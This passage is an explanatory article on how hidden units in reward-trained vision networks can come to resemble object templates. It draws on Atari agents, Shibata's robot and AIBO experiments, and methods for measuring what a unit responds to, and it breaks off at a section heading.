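# How hidden units specialise in vision networks trained only by reward

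## What does it mean to train a vision network by reward alone?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result, and training adjusts the agent so that later actions earn more. When the agent sees its surroundings only through a stream of images, a neural network has to turn those images into actions. Training this network by reward alone means that every weight, including those in the layers that process the image, changes only through a signal computed from reward. The network receives no labels such as "cat" or "truck", which an image classifier is given with every training picture. Researchers who have looked inside such networks still report internal elements that respond to particular objects.

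The method is older than the game-playing agents that made it famous. Shibata, Okabe and Ito (2001), in *Direct-Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning Using a Layered Neural Network*, fed raw visual signals into a network and used reward to train the whole path from a robot's sensors to its motors. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied one network design to seven Atari games. It beat earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, recount that later agents passed human scores on every game in the standard Atari set. The 2013 network is small enough to serve as a worked example.

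### From pixels to hidden units

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. Mnih and colleagues reduced each 210 by 160 pixel colour Atari screen to 84 by 84 grey values and stacked the last four frames, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The resulting input has 28,224 numbers, and nothing in it marks where one object ends and another begins.

A hidden unit is a computing element between a network's input and output. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs a number called its activation. In most vision networks, the activation equals the sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Training changes the weights and constants but not the connections between units.

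The 2013 network has two kinds of layer, dense and convolutional. In a dense layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. A dense unit attached directly to the Atari image would have 28,224 weights, which one could print as four pictures of the screen. In a convolutional layer, each unit takes input from only a small patch, and units at different positions share one set of weights, called a filter. One filter applied across the whole image is a channel, and its output is a map of activations. The network's first layer has 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels, moved four pixels at a time, so each channel produces a 20 by 20 map from 256 weights. The second layer is also convolutional, with 32 filters. It is followed by a dense layer of 256 units and then one output for each action the game allows.

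A convolutional filter that responds to a ball in one corner of the screen will also respond to the same ball in the middle, because the network is designed to apply the same filter at every position. Dense layers have no built-in tolerance to position. *Functions that Emerge through End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Shibata, 2017) reviews some twenty years of reward-trained networks. Nearly all of them lacked convolution, so any tolerance to position they had must have come from training.

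### Image, action, reward

At each step the agent receives an image, picks an action, and gets back a reward and the next image. In the Atari work the reward was the change in the game score, with every gain set to +1 and every loss to −1. In a 2003 experiment by Shibata, a small wheeled robot received reward only while pushing a box. Mnih and colleagues note that a reward may also come thousands of steps after the action that led to it.

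A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. A value is the total reward the agent can expect from some point on, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. Murphy (2024) sorts the standard methods in *Reinforcement Learning* according to which of these the agent learns.

In Q-learning, the network estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Actor-critic methods learn a policy and a value together. The actor assigns a probability to each action, and the critic predicts how much reward will follow. Training makes the chosen action more probable if the outcome is better than the critic predicted, and less probable if it is worse.

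### The prediction error

For Q-learning, the prediction error is

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where r is the reward that followed action a, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The first two terms make up the target: one step of actual reward plus the network's own estimate of everything after it.

For example, in a paddle game with γ = 0.9, the network might predict a value of 0.50 for moving up. The agent moves up, the score does not change, and the network's estimates for the three actions available on the next screen are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.22. The move looks better than predicted, so the update should raise its estimate. If the move had lost the last point of the game, there would be no next screen to evaluate, and δ would be −1 − 0.50 = −1.50.

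If the estimates were stored in a table, with one entry for each situation and action, a step size of 0.1 would move the entry from 0.50 to 0.522 and leave the others unchanged. A network has no separate entries, so an update for one image can also change the estimates for others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, Rojas and Lee (2026) analyse the simplest case, where the prediction is a weighted sum of fixed features and the estimate moves by the step size times δ times the squared length of the feature vector. When one update covers several images, each estimate also moves according to how much its features overlap with those of the other images. In their tests on a pendulum task and the Atari game Breakout, the gap between the error used in the update and the resulting change in the estimate was wider for more nonlinear networks. An update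 from one screen therefore changes the estimates for other screens, and the activations of the hidden units determine which ones.

### How the error reaches a hidden unit

Backpropagation calculates how each weight contributed to the error. It starts at the output for the action the agent took, which in the 2013 network is a weighted sum of the 256 dense activations. When δ is positive, it pushes each active unit up if the unit's weight to this output is positive, and down if that weight is negative. The size of the push is δ times that weight. The unit's incoming weights then change in proportion to the push and to the input each one carried. The same rule applies to earlier layers. In a convolutional layer, all positions share the same filter, so the changes from every position are added together.

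A unit whose activation is zero for an image gets no update from that image. If its activation is zero for every image, the unit never changes again. Such a unit is commonly called dead, the term Norton (2026) uses in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*.

This calculation uses only δ, the current weights and the current activations, with no object labels. A screen with the ball near the paddle differs from one with the ball far away only in its pixel values and in the reward that tends to follow. If the ball's position predicts reward, weights that register the position reduce the error, and repeated updates favour them. This is the basic reason to expect object detectors, but it is a limited one, because the updates equally favour weights that register any other pattern of pixels that predicts reward as well.

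Mnih and colleagues wrote that their agents "must *learn* to detect objects on their own", unlike rival methods that received a separate input for each of the 128 screen colours. In many Atari games, those inputs are close to a map of the objects. Their evidence was game scores and a plot in which predicted value rose when an enemy appeared and fell after a torpedo hit it. They did not measure what any hidden unit responded to.

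### What does not count as reward-only training

Whether a vision network is trained by reward alone depends on which calculations changed the weights of its encoder, the part of the network that processes the image. Many agents described as trained by reinforcement learning have encoders that were trained partly or wholly by other methods.

Some designers train the encoder on other data before attaching it to the agent. *Vision Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares pretrained encoders with randomly initialised ones on three robot-manipulation tasks. All the pretrained encoders helped under PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, but only one helped under another method, EXPO. The paper's suggested explanation is that PPO updates the encoder using both the actor's and the critic's errors, while EXPO uses only the critic's. With the encoder that helped under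 both methods, maps of the influential image regions shifted from a square nut to the peg as the robot began to aim. This is the kind of object-specific response at issue in reward-trained networks, but pretraining had shaped this encoder before reward training began.

Other agents learn from both reward and an added loss (a quantity that training tries to make small). *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025) describes two well-known examples. SAC+AE also has to reconstruct the input image, and CURL has to place matching images close together in its internal representation and mismatched ones far apart. An added loss can contribute more than reward to a useful representation. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the agent DreamerV2, tested this on 55 tasks by stopping one training signal at a time from shaping the agent's internal representation. Without the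 image-reconstruction signal, performance fell on 51 tasks and rose on 3. Without the reward signal, it fell on 22 and rose on 15. The successor agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) also relied mainly on reconstruction. Finding a unit that detects objects in a Dreamer agent is therefore poor evidence that reward alone can produce one.

Agents that also learn by imitation are the last group that can be confused with those trained by reward alone. VPT, a 2022 agent for the game Minecraft, first copied the recorded keyboard and mouse actions of paid human players, and only then learned from reward. The agent in *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) combines reward with both imitation and image reconstruction. Its actor is penalised for departing from an expert's actions, and a decoder reconstructs the images. An expert's actions provide a good deal of information at every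 step about which things on the screen matter, whereas reward may be absent for long stretches.

Some common practices fit the definition, or nearly fit it. Domain randomisation varies colours, lighting or camera position during training, which changes the images but not the source of the training signal. PPO usually includes a small bonus for keeping the actor's choices varied. This bonus is not strictly reward, but it sets no target for what the encoder should represent. Reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards for promising behaviour, needs more care. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and may learn to touch it repeatedly. The agent is still trained by reward alone, but the designer has tied reward directly to one object, the ball.

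### Three claims that good play does not settle

One claim is that reward produces template-like units, whose incoming weights or preferred image resemble a particular object or view. High scores do not establish this, because an agent can play well with an encoder that has learned nothing. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) gave Pong agents random convolutional filters and never trained them, so reward changed only the later layers. All five agents finished between +16 and +20, in a game where scores run from −21 to +21, but their average score took at least 8.9 times as many steps to reach zero as it did when reward also trained the encoder. Template-like units could still have formed in the trained layers above the random filters, but their presence cannot be inferred from the scores alone. Some games also require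 little vision. Norton reports that in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, pressing "up" on every frame earns about 65% of the best score.

An agent may also rely on a different object from the one a human player would use. In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down. Blüml and colleagues describe earlier work in which agents judged the ball's height from that paddle. Maps of the influential image regions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which would have seemed to confirm that the network had a ball detector. But the agents performed worse when the experimenters hid the opponent or changed how it moved.

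Another claim is that some units are invariant, meaning that their activation hardly changes when the lighting or background does. An agent that trains and plays under one colour scheme can depend on the exact shade of a wall without losing any reward. Blüml and colleagues altered Atari games by changing colours or simplifying the play, in ways meant to make them no harder for people. Human players improved in 13 of 15 such variations, while IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that learn from pixels, lost more than half its performance in 10. These results are scores, and many of the changes affected the rules rather than the look of the game, so the drops can't be traced to particular hidden units. They do show that a high score in the original game is not enough to infer invariance.

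The last claim is that hidden units divide the labour, with different units carrying different parts of what the task needs. A large number of active units is not evidence of this, because active units can duplicate one another. In Norton's ordinary Pong agents, with trained encoders, nearly all 64 units of the first dense layer were active. In the two best of these agents, all 64 units of the next layer were active as well, yet their activity varied along only about 11 to 13 effective dimensions, by a standard measure of how widely variation is spread. Counts of active units also depend on things unrelated to how a task splits up. Norton at first interpreted the small counts in agents with random encoders as a measure of a game's complexity, but withdrew that interpretation later in 2026, after subtracting the average Pong screen from every input had raised the count from between 3 and 6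 units to between 59 and 63, with the game and the encoder unchanged.

Shibata, a long-time advocate of reward-only training, doubts that the functions these networks learn have clear locations inside them. On this view, "ball detector" is a label people attach afterwards, and a network could play expertly with its functions spread across all its units.

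## How can reward turn a hidden unit into a template?

Shibata's doubt is about where a whole function, such as detecting a ball, is located in a network. It is easier to describe what the incoming weights of a single hidden unit can become. If a dense unit is connected directly to the image, its weights after training are exactly its starting weights plus a sum of the images the agent received, each multiplied by an error signal. That sum can look like a picture, and it can resemble a particular object if reward separates images with that object from images without it.

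In the 1980s, researchers were still working out how to train hidden units. In a dissertation, Anderson (1986) compared several methods on the same tasks, including backpropagation, which was then new, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm by Andrew Barto and colleagues. Shibata's robots and the Atari agents combine backpropagation with reinforcement learning.

### The update for one unit

Let x be the image as a list of pixel values, and let w be the unit's incoming weights, one per pixel. The unit's summed input, a, is the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. An activation function φ (phi) turns a into the activation φ(a), which reaches the output through an outgoing weight v. The output is the network's prediction, and δ is the prediction error.

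Training tries to shrink ½δ² and treats the target as fixed. Suppose the weight from pixel i grows by a tiny amount. The summed input then grows by that amount times xᵢ. The activation changes by φ′(a) times as much, where φ′ is the slope of φ, and the prediction changes by v times as much again. The step that reduces the error fastest is proportional to all of these factors and to δ:

Δw = η δ v φ′(a) x

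Here η (eta) is the step size. The quantities η, δ, v and φ′(a) are single numbers, while x is a whole image, so every update adds a scaled copy of the current image to the weights. After T updates the weights are

w(T) = w(0) + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + k_T x_T, with kₜ = η δₜ vₜ φ′(aₜ)

This is exact for plain gradient steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes the multipliers k, but the weights are still a sum of images. Adam, a popular method that rescales each weight's step separately, distorts the picture pixel by pixel.

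The multipliers determine which images change the unit's incoming weights. An image whose outcome the network predicted correctly has δ = 0 and adds nothing. With the usual activation function, an image that left the unit inactive also adds nothing, because φ′ is zero there. A pixel that was black in every image keeps its starting weight. If the unit's outgoing weight v is negative, the unit accumulates a photographic negative of the object, and its activation falls when the object appears.

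Errors arise well before the reward. If a robot receives a reward of 1 for touching a box, the first errors occur at the last view before contact. Once the network predicts a high value for that view, the view one step earlier leads to a better situation than predicted, which also produces an error. With γ = 0.9, a view ten steps before the last one should eventually have a value of about 0.35. The hidden units therefore add up views of the box at many distances.

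### Four pixels

Take an image of four pixels and an object that brightens the first and last of them, (1, 0, 0, 1). The background has brightness c everywhere. With the object present the image is (1 + c, c, c, 1 + c), and without it (c, c, c, c). Suppose the first image comes with an error of +1 and the second with an error of −1, and hold η, v and φ′(a) at 1. The two updates add up to

(1 + c, c, c, 1 + c) − (c, c, c, c) = (1, 0, 0, 1)

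The background has cancelled and the weights are a picture of the object, although the network never received a label or an outline. The background cancels only if the errors balance. With errors of +1 and −0.5 and a background of 0.4, the sum is (1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 1.2), which still contains some background.

The errors of +1 and −1 were simply given. In real training they come from the network's own predictions, and the negative one needs explaining, since the background alone never leads to a penalty. Let the image with the object bring a reward of 1 and the background alone bring 0, with each trial ending after one image. The weights start at zero, c is 0.5, η is 0.1, and the unit has no constant. The first four updates are:

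| Update | Image | Predicted | Received | Error | Weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With object | 0 | 1 | +1.000 | (0.150, 0.050, 0.050, 0.150) |
| 2 | Background only | 0.200 | 0 | −0.200 | (0.140, 0.040, 0.040, 0.140) |
| 3 | With object | 0.460 | 1 | +0.540 | (0.221, 0.067, 0.067, 0.221) |
| 4 | Background only | 0.288 | 0 | −0.288 | (0.207, 0.053, 0.053, 0.207) |

The first update adds the whole image to the weights, including the background. The network then predicts some reward for the bare background but receives none, and the negative error subtracts part of the background from the weights. After several hundred repetitions, the weights settle near (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), which is the object with negative values for its surroundings. If the unit also has a trainable constant, the weights end at about (0.50, −0.17, −0.17, 0.50). The weights resemble the object in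 both cases, but their exact values depend on details of the network unrelated to the object.

A unit with such weights responds according to how closely an image matches them. Among images with the same total energy (the sum of the squared pixel values), the one with the same pattern as the weights gives the largest summed input. If the energy varies, a brighter image can give a larger sum even though it matches less well. For weights of (1, 0, 0, 1), the object on a black background gives a sum of 2, while a blank wall of brightness 2 gives a sum of 4.

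The calculation does not refer to objects, so a shadow that fell across the second pixel whenever the reward came would also appear in the picture. An object that turns up all over the image blurs in the picture, because its copies land on different weights.

### Several units, and filters

All the hidden units in a layer receive the same image and, when the network has one output, the same prediction error. Their updates differ only in v and φ′(a). Two units that start with identical incoming and outgoing weights therefore stay identical, which is why designers start networks from random weights. These weights are usually small, which makes the template easier to see, because w(0) stays in the sum permanently and a large random start would obscure the template with noise.

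Small random starting weights don't by themselves make each unit specialise in a different object. While all the units are active and their outgoing weights v have changed little, each unit accumulates the same sum of images, scaled by its own v. The units therefore learn stronger or weaker copies of the same picture, some with the sign reversed. They start to differ when they are active for different images, because each then sums a different set. A unit that is active for two rewarded objects can end up with both in its picture. Once the layer as a whole predicts the reward well, δ shrinks and the weights stop changing, even if some of the pictures are incomplete.

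In a network that controls movement, training passes back more than one error. *Dynamic Reinforcement Learning for Actors* (Shibata, 2025) describes the conventional rule for continuous motion. Training moves the actor's outputs towards the motion the agent made when the prediction error is positive, and away from it when the error is negative. Suppose a hidden unit drives the left wheel of a two-wheeled robot through a positive weight. Training adds to the unit's weights the images in which extra speed on that wheel turned out better than predicted, and subtracts those in which it turned out worse. Speeding up the left wheel turns the robot right, so the weights may come to resemble a box in the right half of the view. This is a template for a situation that calls for a right turn, and it includes the box because the box's position shows which way to steer.

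Convolution changes what the picture can contain, because all positions share one filter and the sum therefore runs over patches of the image. Suppose the four pixels lie in a row and a filter covers two of them at a time. The object (1, 0, 0, 1) then has three patches: (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). If all three positions receive equal pushes and the background cancels as before, the filter becomes (1, 1), which doesn't include the dark gap in the middle of the object. The gap still appears in the channel's map of activations, which is 1, 0, 1 on a black background, and a later layer has to detect it there.

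Each 8 by 8 filter in the first layer of the 2013 Atari network covers less than 1% of the screen. Such a filter could depict a ball a few pixels wide, but only part of anything larger, often an edge. Units in higher layers combine many patches, but their incoming weights multiply activations, so the weights become a sum of activation patterns instead of images, and nobody can read that sum as a picture. Researchers were already training filters by reward in the 1990s. In *Reinforcement Learning of Visually Guided Goal Directed Movement*, Toombs (1997) applied Q-learning to filter networks in artificial creatures called animats, which had to approach a circle.

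### Looking at the weights

A researcher can view a dense unit's weights as an image by placing each weight at the position of its pixel and showing zero as mid-grey, positive weights as lighter and negative weights as darker. Colour inputs need a separate picture for each colour channel. If the researcher saved the starting weights, subtracting them first is better because the difference shows only what training changed.

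A recognisable picture in the incoming weights of this kind of unit does not by itself show that reward shaped the unit, because the weights become a sum of images whatever the rewards are. If an experimenter shuffled the rewards so that they were unrelated to what was in view, the errors would still multiply real camera images, and the weights could still faintly resemble a room or a robot. Smooth weights are also weak evidence, since neighbouring pixels in camera images tend to have similar values and their weights therefore change together. A better test compares a network trained on the true rewards with one trained on shuffled rewards and the same images. If the object stands out only in the first network, its appearance in the weights is due to reward.

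The absence of a picture is not conclusive either, because the network's prediction depends on all its units together. Two units with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), each with an outgoing weight of 1, together predict exactly what a single unit with weights (1, 0, 0, 1) would, even though neither looks like the object.

### Codes for space in the early simulations

Two of Shibata's early studies were more about the layout of space than about objects. In *Reinforcement learning when visual sensory signals are directly given as inputs*, Shibata and Okabe (1997) used visual cells that each covered a small part of the field of view. After training, the hidden layer represented spatial information smoothly, so neighbouring situations had similar activations. It also magnified the region that seemed important for the task, so a small change of situation there changed the hidden activations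 greatly.

They also compared two trained systems whose agents moved differently in the same environment, and the hidden layers developed different representations. This fits the weight formula, in which the error attached to an image determines how much the image counts and with which sign. The comparison can't completely isolate the effect of the errors, because an agent that moves differently also sees different views, or the same views in different proportions. But it does count against the idea that the hidden units merely recorded whatever was in front of the sensor.

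In 2001, Shibata and colleagues extended this to two simulated tasks for a mobile robot, one that required stereo vision and one in which the robot had to avoid an obstacle. In both cases they found what they called an abstract representation of space in the hidden layer, which nobody had built in. They also concluded that visual cells with a narrow view make learning faster and more stable, because each cell carries only local information about the surroundings. The update rule offers a reason, since it leaves a cell's weight unchanged when the cell has no signal. An object on the left therefore does not disturb what the network has learned from the cells on the right.

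A smooth map of space is not a set of templates, or at least not of object templates. A unit in such a map may respond to a target slightly to the left and fairly near, and less as the target moves away. Its weights could still resemble a picture of the average view in that situation. Another of Shibata's experiments suggests that the codes can be more general than any one picture. An agent had two kinds of sensor and two kinds of motor, and could do its task with any pairing. According to Shibata, once it had learned three of the four pairings, it learned the last one drastically faster. A hidden unit that represents the same location through either sensor would explain this. Such a unit would have a separate set of incoming weights for each sensor, and the two sets need not look alike.

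### From a strip of 64 signals to a camera

The move to real robots began with a simple monochrome sensor. In *Direct-vision-based reinforcement learning in a real mobile robot*, Iida, Sugisaka and Shibata (2003) gave a robot this sensor, and it learned from scratch to reach a target object. The visual signals arrived late, which caused a problem because the update rule multiplies the error by whatever image the network has at that moment. A delay therefore pairs the error with the wrong image. To correct for this, they trained the actor with the critic's output from two time steps ahead.

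Shibata's report on a grant for 2001 and 2002 describes a robot that was rewarded for reaching a black cylinder. Its first sensor supplied a single line of 64 signals. Shibata then fitted a tiny camera that supplied a two-dimensional image of 1,536 signals, and the robot learned the same task in hardly any more trials, although more inputs are usually expected to slow learning.

Shibata was not satisfied with it, because a robot can reach a black object without a template of a cylinder, by keeping the centre of the dark area in the middle of the image and driving forward. Success at this task is therefore poor evidence that any hidden unit had learned the object's shape.

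In the next, harder task, the robot had to reach a long box lying on its side and push it. Shibata and Iida (2003), in *Acquisition of box pushing by direct-vision-based reinforcement learning*, report that a real robot with a camera learned suitable actions without any image processing, control method or information about the task. This is the robot that earned reward only while pushing, and its network set the speed of both wheels directly. To push a long box, the robot has to take some account of the box's orientation, so finding the centre of a dark area is probably not enough. But the result still concerns behaviour, and a network could do this task with templates of the box at various angles or with units that respond only to the slope of an edge.

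All of these robots worked in plain surroundings, or at least with a target that stood out. *Autonomous, Harmonious and Purposive Acquisition of Various Functions of Robots by Reinforcement*, Shibata's summary of the 2003–2006 project, also describes a robot that learned to reach an object among other objects and colourful leaflets, though he claims success only "in some degree".

### The AIBO that learned to kiss

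Shibata's best-known experiment used AIBO, Sony's robot dog. Shibata and Tomohiko Kawano published it in papers in 2008 and 2009. One AIBO, which carried the network and a camera, had to find its way to a second, stationary AIBO and touch it, which the researchers called a kiss. The network had no convolutional layers and learned by Q-learning.

In *A challenge towards how far the emergence of higher functions can be*, Shibata (2011) describes how the robot received a reward for a kiss and a punishment for losing sight of its partner. The input was 6,000 image signals, about four times as many as in the work with the small camera. The researchers varied the background and the lighting. The trained robot kissed its partner in 80 to 90% of attempts.

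The robot learned to turn its head towards its partner before it learned to walk to it, and the claim about hidden units comes from this earlier stage. Shibata reports that reinforcement learning produced neurons, his word for hidden units, that recognised the partner whatever the background or lighting. This brief claim is probably the earliest of its kind for a real robot with a camera. The 2011 report identifies the units by their responses. It gives no figure for their selectivity, no comparison with an untrained network, and no description of their weights, so it does not establish that they were templates, with weights that form a picture of an AIBO.

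The weight formula makes such a picture plausible, though, and the experiment favoured it in several ways. Turning the head towards the partner brings the partner near the middle of the image, so its copies roughly overlap and add up. Varying the background also helps. Suppose a unit adds 100 images of the partner, each with a different background and the same multiplier. The partner's part of the sum grows a hundredfold, while details that differ between backgrounds partly cancel and grow only about tenfold, if they vary independently. What the backgrounds have in common also grows a hundredfold, and only negative errors on images without the partner can remove it.

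In the walking task, the punishment provided those negative errors. The penalty for losing sight of the partner depended directly on whether the partner was in the image, so it was close to a label. The network still had to learn which pixels mattered, but the reward differed between "partner visible" and "partner gone", much as in the four-pixel example. A unit that detects the partner is therefore less surprising here than it would be in a task that rewarded only the kiss. Varied backgrounds and lighting also don't guarantee that the unit registers the partner's shape, because it could respond instead to a patch of colour or a bright outline that stays visible throughout.

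### An arrow is not one picture

A later experiment in the same project was a harder test of the template idea. A movable camera viewed pictures of arrows on a monitor. After an arrow disappeared, moving the camera in the direction the arrow had pointed earned a reward. The network was recurrent, meaning that some activations fed back into it at the next step, so it could retain information. After training the network with four arrow patterns, Shibata found neurons that represented the arrow's direction and continued to do so after the arrow disappeared.

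Arrows that point the same way but differ in shape have no single picture in common. A unit can still respond alike to all of them if its weights add up their images and subtract those of arrows pointing the other way. The weight formula leads naturally to such a composite. It would work well for the training arrows and less well for a new one, depending on how many pixels the new arrow shared with them.

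The results on new arrows are consistent with a composite but do not prove it. Shibata (2009), in an earlier annual report on the project, described a neuron that retained the direction regardless of the arrow's shape, but said that the network generalised poorly to other arrows and that training was slow and sometimes failed. In 2011 he reported some generalisation to an arrow left out of training. He also tried adding information about edges to the input, which would make arrows of different shades or thicknesses more alike. He ran out of time to show a benefit with reward, and demonstrated the improvement only in a simulation that used supervised learning, where the network is given the correct answers.

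### Can anyone point to the function?

In 2017, Shibata preferred to say that functions rather than representations emerge, because training also produces the processing that leads up to a pattern of activations. He did not see these experiments as a catalogue of detectors. He also doubted that such a function has a clear location, which at first sight conflicts with his own report of neurons that recognised an AIBO.

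A hidden unit can be a perfect template for an object even if recognition doesn't depend on that unit alone. Early in training, many units accumulate scaled copies of the same sum of images. If ten of them contribute equally to the output, each one's weights may show the object clearly, yet switching off any one removes only a tenth of their joint effect. A researcher who printed only one unit's weights might take it for the sole detector, although the other nine contribute just as much.

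Some functions in Shibata's recurrent networks were spread across neurons in a stronger sense. In one simulation, an agent had to catch a moving object that often became invisible on the way. The network had to remember when to make the catch, and that time varied continuously with the object's speed and direction. Shibata's 2011 report explains that one neuron's value depended on how long the object took to cross the last region before it might disappear. That value shifted the time at which another neuron became active, and several neurons passed the delay along in turn until the catch. Each of these neurons had a describable part in the prediction, but none contained it alone.

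Another of the simulations suggests the opposite. An agent had to step on a switch, where a signal indicated which of two goals to go to. In the trained network, Shibata found one group of neurons that represented having stepped on the switch and a separate group for heading to each goal. He then exchanged values in the hidden layer while the agent was moving, and the agent changed course. When this sent it to the wrong goal, it went back to the switch, checked the signal again and continued to the right one. The exchange is better evidence than a match between activations and behaviour, because it shows that the agent's course depended on the values he changed. However, it locates the function in groups of units, and those groups represent stages of a task, not things in an image.

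The 2011 report does not describe switching off the AIBO network's partner-recognising neurons and observing where the head turned. Without that test, we can't tell whether those neurons were essential to the head-turning or were just a few among many that did the same job.

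## How do researchers measure what a hidden unit responds to?

Shibata's 2011 report left open how selective the AIBO network's partner-recognising units were and whether the robot needed them. Researchers can now investigate both questions, using methods that mostly come from work on image classifiers, where the training labels also provide categories to test units against. A reward-trained network has no labels, so the researcher has to supply the categories, for example from a simulator's record of where each object is.

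### One unit under four conditions

A researcher could collect images with and without an object, in bright and dim light, and average a unit's activation under each of the four conditions. The table shows these averages for two imaginary units.

| Unit | Object, bright | Object, dim | No object, bright | No object, dim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Bright-only | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

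The steady unit's activation averages 0.5 overall, 0.85 with the object and 0.15 without it, so the object moves the activation 0.35 above or below the overall average. The average is 0.55 in bright light and 0.45 in dim light, so lighting moves the activation only 0.05 from the overall average. To divide the variance between the two, the researcher squares the distance of each of the four conditions from the overall average. The squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, which add up to 0.50. The object contributes 4 × 0.35² = 0.49 of this total and lighting contributes 4 × 0.05² = 0.01, so the object accounts for 98% of the variance and lighting for 2%.

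A common alternative is the index (A − B)/(A + B), where A is the larger of two average activations and B the smaller. It runs from 0, when the two are equal, to 1, when the unit is active under only one condition. For the steady unit, the index is (0.85 − 0.15)/(0.85 + 0.15) = 0.7 for the object and (0.55 − 0.45)/(0.55 + 0.45) = 0.1 for lighting, so the unit is selective for the object and nearly invariant to lighting.

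In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) applied a neuroscience-inspired version of this index to image classifiers. Their A is the unit's average activation for the category that excites it most, and B is its average across all other categories. Because the top category is picked after looking at the data, chance alone pushes the index above zero, even in an untrained network. Morcos and colleagues point out that the index can also be low for a unit that carries a little information about every category.

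An object index alone can miss a unit's dependence on lighting. The bright-only unit has an object index of 0.67, almost the same as the steady unit's 0.7, but it doesn't respond to the object at all in dim light. Its lighting index, also 0.67, shows this dependence. So does the variance in its response. The object and the lighting each account for a third of it, and their interaction accounts for the rest.

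The index also depends on where zero lies. Adding 1 to all the steady unit's activations would cut its object index from 0.7 to 0.23 but leave the variance shares unchanged. Dividing every activation by 100 would also leave the variance shares unchanged, so a barely active unit can score 98%. The shares also describe only the four averages and ignore how much the responses to individual images vary around them. A dead unit is perfectly invariant to everything, so a measure of invariance means little without a measure of selectivity.

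### Images that excite a unit

To use an index, the researcher must first guess what the unit might respond to. The simplest way to find candidates is to run a large collection of images through the network and look at those that activate the unit most strongly, often with the responsive region outlined. The researcher then has to work out what the images have in common. If a unit's top twenty Pong frames all show the ball close to a paddle, the unit may respond to the ball, the paddle or the narrow gap between them.

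The images that activate a unit most also don't show how it responds to ordinary images. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) repeats earlier advice to display images from several levels of activation instead of only the highest. The results are limited too by which images were collected. Frames recorded from an agent contain only the situations that its own play leads to, so a skilled agent's frames may hardly ever show a lost ball.

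Researchers can also synthesise an image that strongly activates a unit. They hold the weights fixed, start from random noise, and use backpropagation to change each pixel in the direction that raises the unit's activation. For a dense unit attached directly to the image, the result matches the pattern of the unit's weights, provided the image's total energy (the sum of its squared pixel values) is fixed. The method is more useful for units in higher layers, whose weights can't be viewed as an image. But the search can easily produce patterns that resemble no real scene, so researchers add penalties or other constraints to keep the image natural.

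Those constraints were not enough for game-playing agents. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that the usual methods produced images far outside the range of valid game screens. They instead trained a second network, a generator, on 10,000 frames from an agent's play and searched among the screens it could produce. For an agent that played the submarine game Seaquest, many of the screens that maximised an action's value showed the oxygen nearly gone, whichever action the researchers picked. Surfacing is the only sensible action in that state, and in further games suffocation was the agent's main cause of death. The search targeted the network's outputs rather than its hidden units. Using a generator also makes it hard to tell which parts of a picture come from the generator rather than the agent.

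In *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, Luo, Green and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated drone by reward to collect cubes, then synthesised a preferred image for each of its three actions. The image for "left" had a block on the left, and the one for "right" had a block on the right. The preferred images for a drone that had trained only briefly were noise, so the blocks were a result of training, at least in the one network of each kind that they examined.

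Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a preferred image can be misleading. They added a small circuit to an image classifier so that a unit that responded to feathers in photographs had a doughnut as its preferred image. When they altered the whole output layer in this way, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found a problem in a network that had not been tampered with. If a preferred image for "cat" shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations it produced were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for unrelated photographs were. The similarity increased only in the last third.

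They also proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images give a unit's highest and lowest activations can't guarantee even a correct guess about whether a new image's activation will be closer to the highest or the lowest. They recommend using preferred images to form hypotheses and advise against using them to confirm one.

A newer method, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), adjusts the image until activations throughout the network have the same distribution as they do for real reference images, rather than maximising the activation. For a hidden unit, the references are the image patches that excite it most. The method gives less weight to activations that do not contribute to the unit, such as those for the grass behind a bird when the unit detects beaks. For one classifier, a separate recognition network identified the intended category in 66.6% of VITAL's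 images, compared with 29.9% for the best older method tested and 69.1% for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's images easier to interpret.

This partly answers the objection about unnatural images, but the method reproduces the content of the reference images in its result. If every reference patch shows a ball beside a paddle, a clearer picture of both will not show which one the unit responds to. Görgün and colleagues tested networks trained on labelled photographs, so it is still unclear how well the method works on game screens.

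### Images that leave the response unchanged

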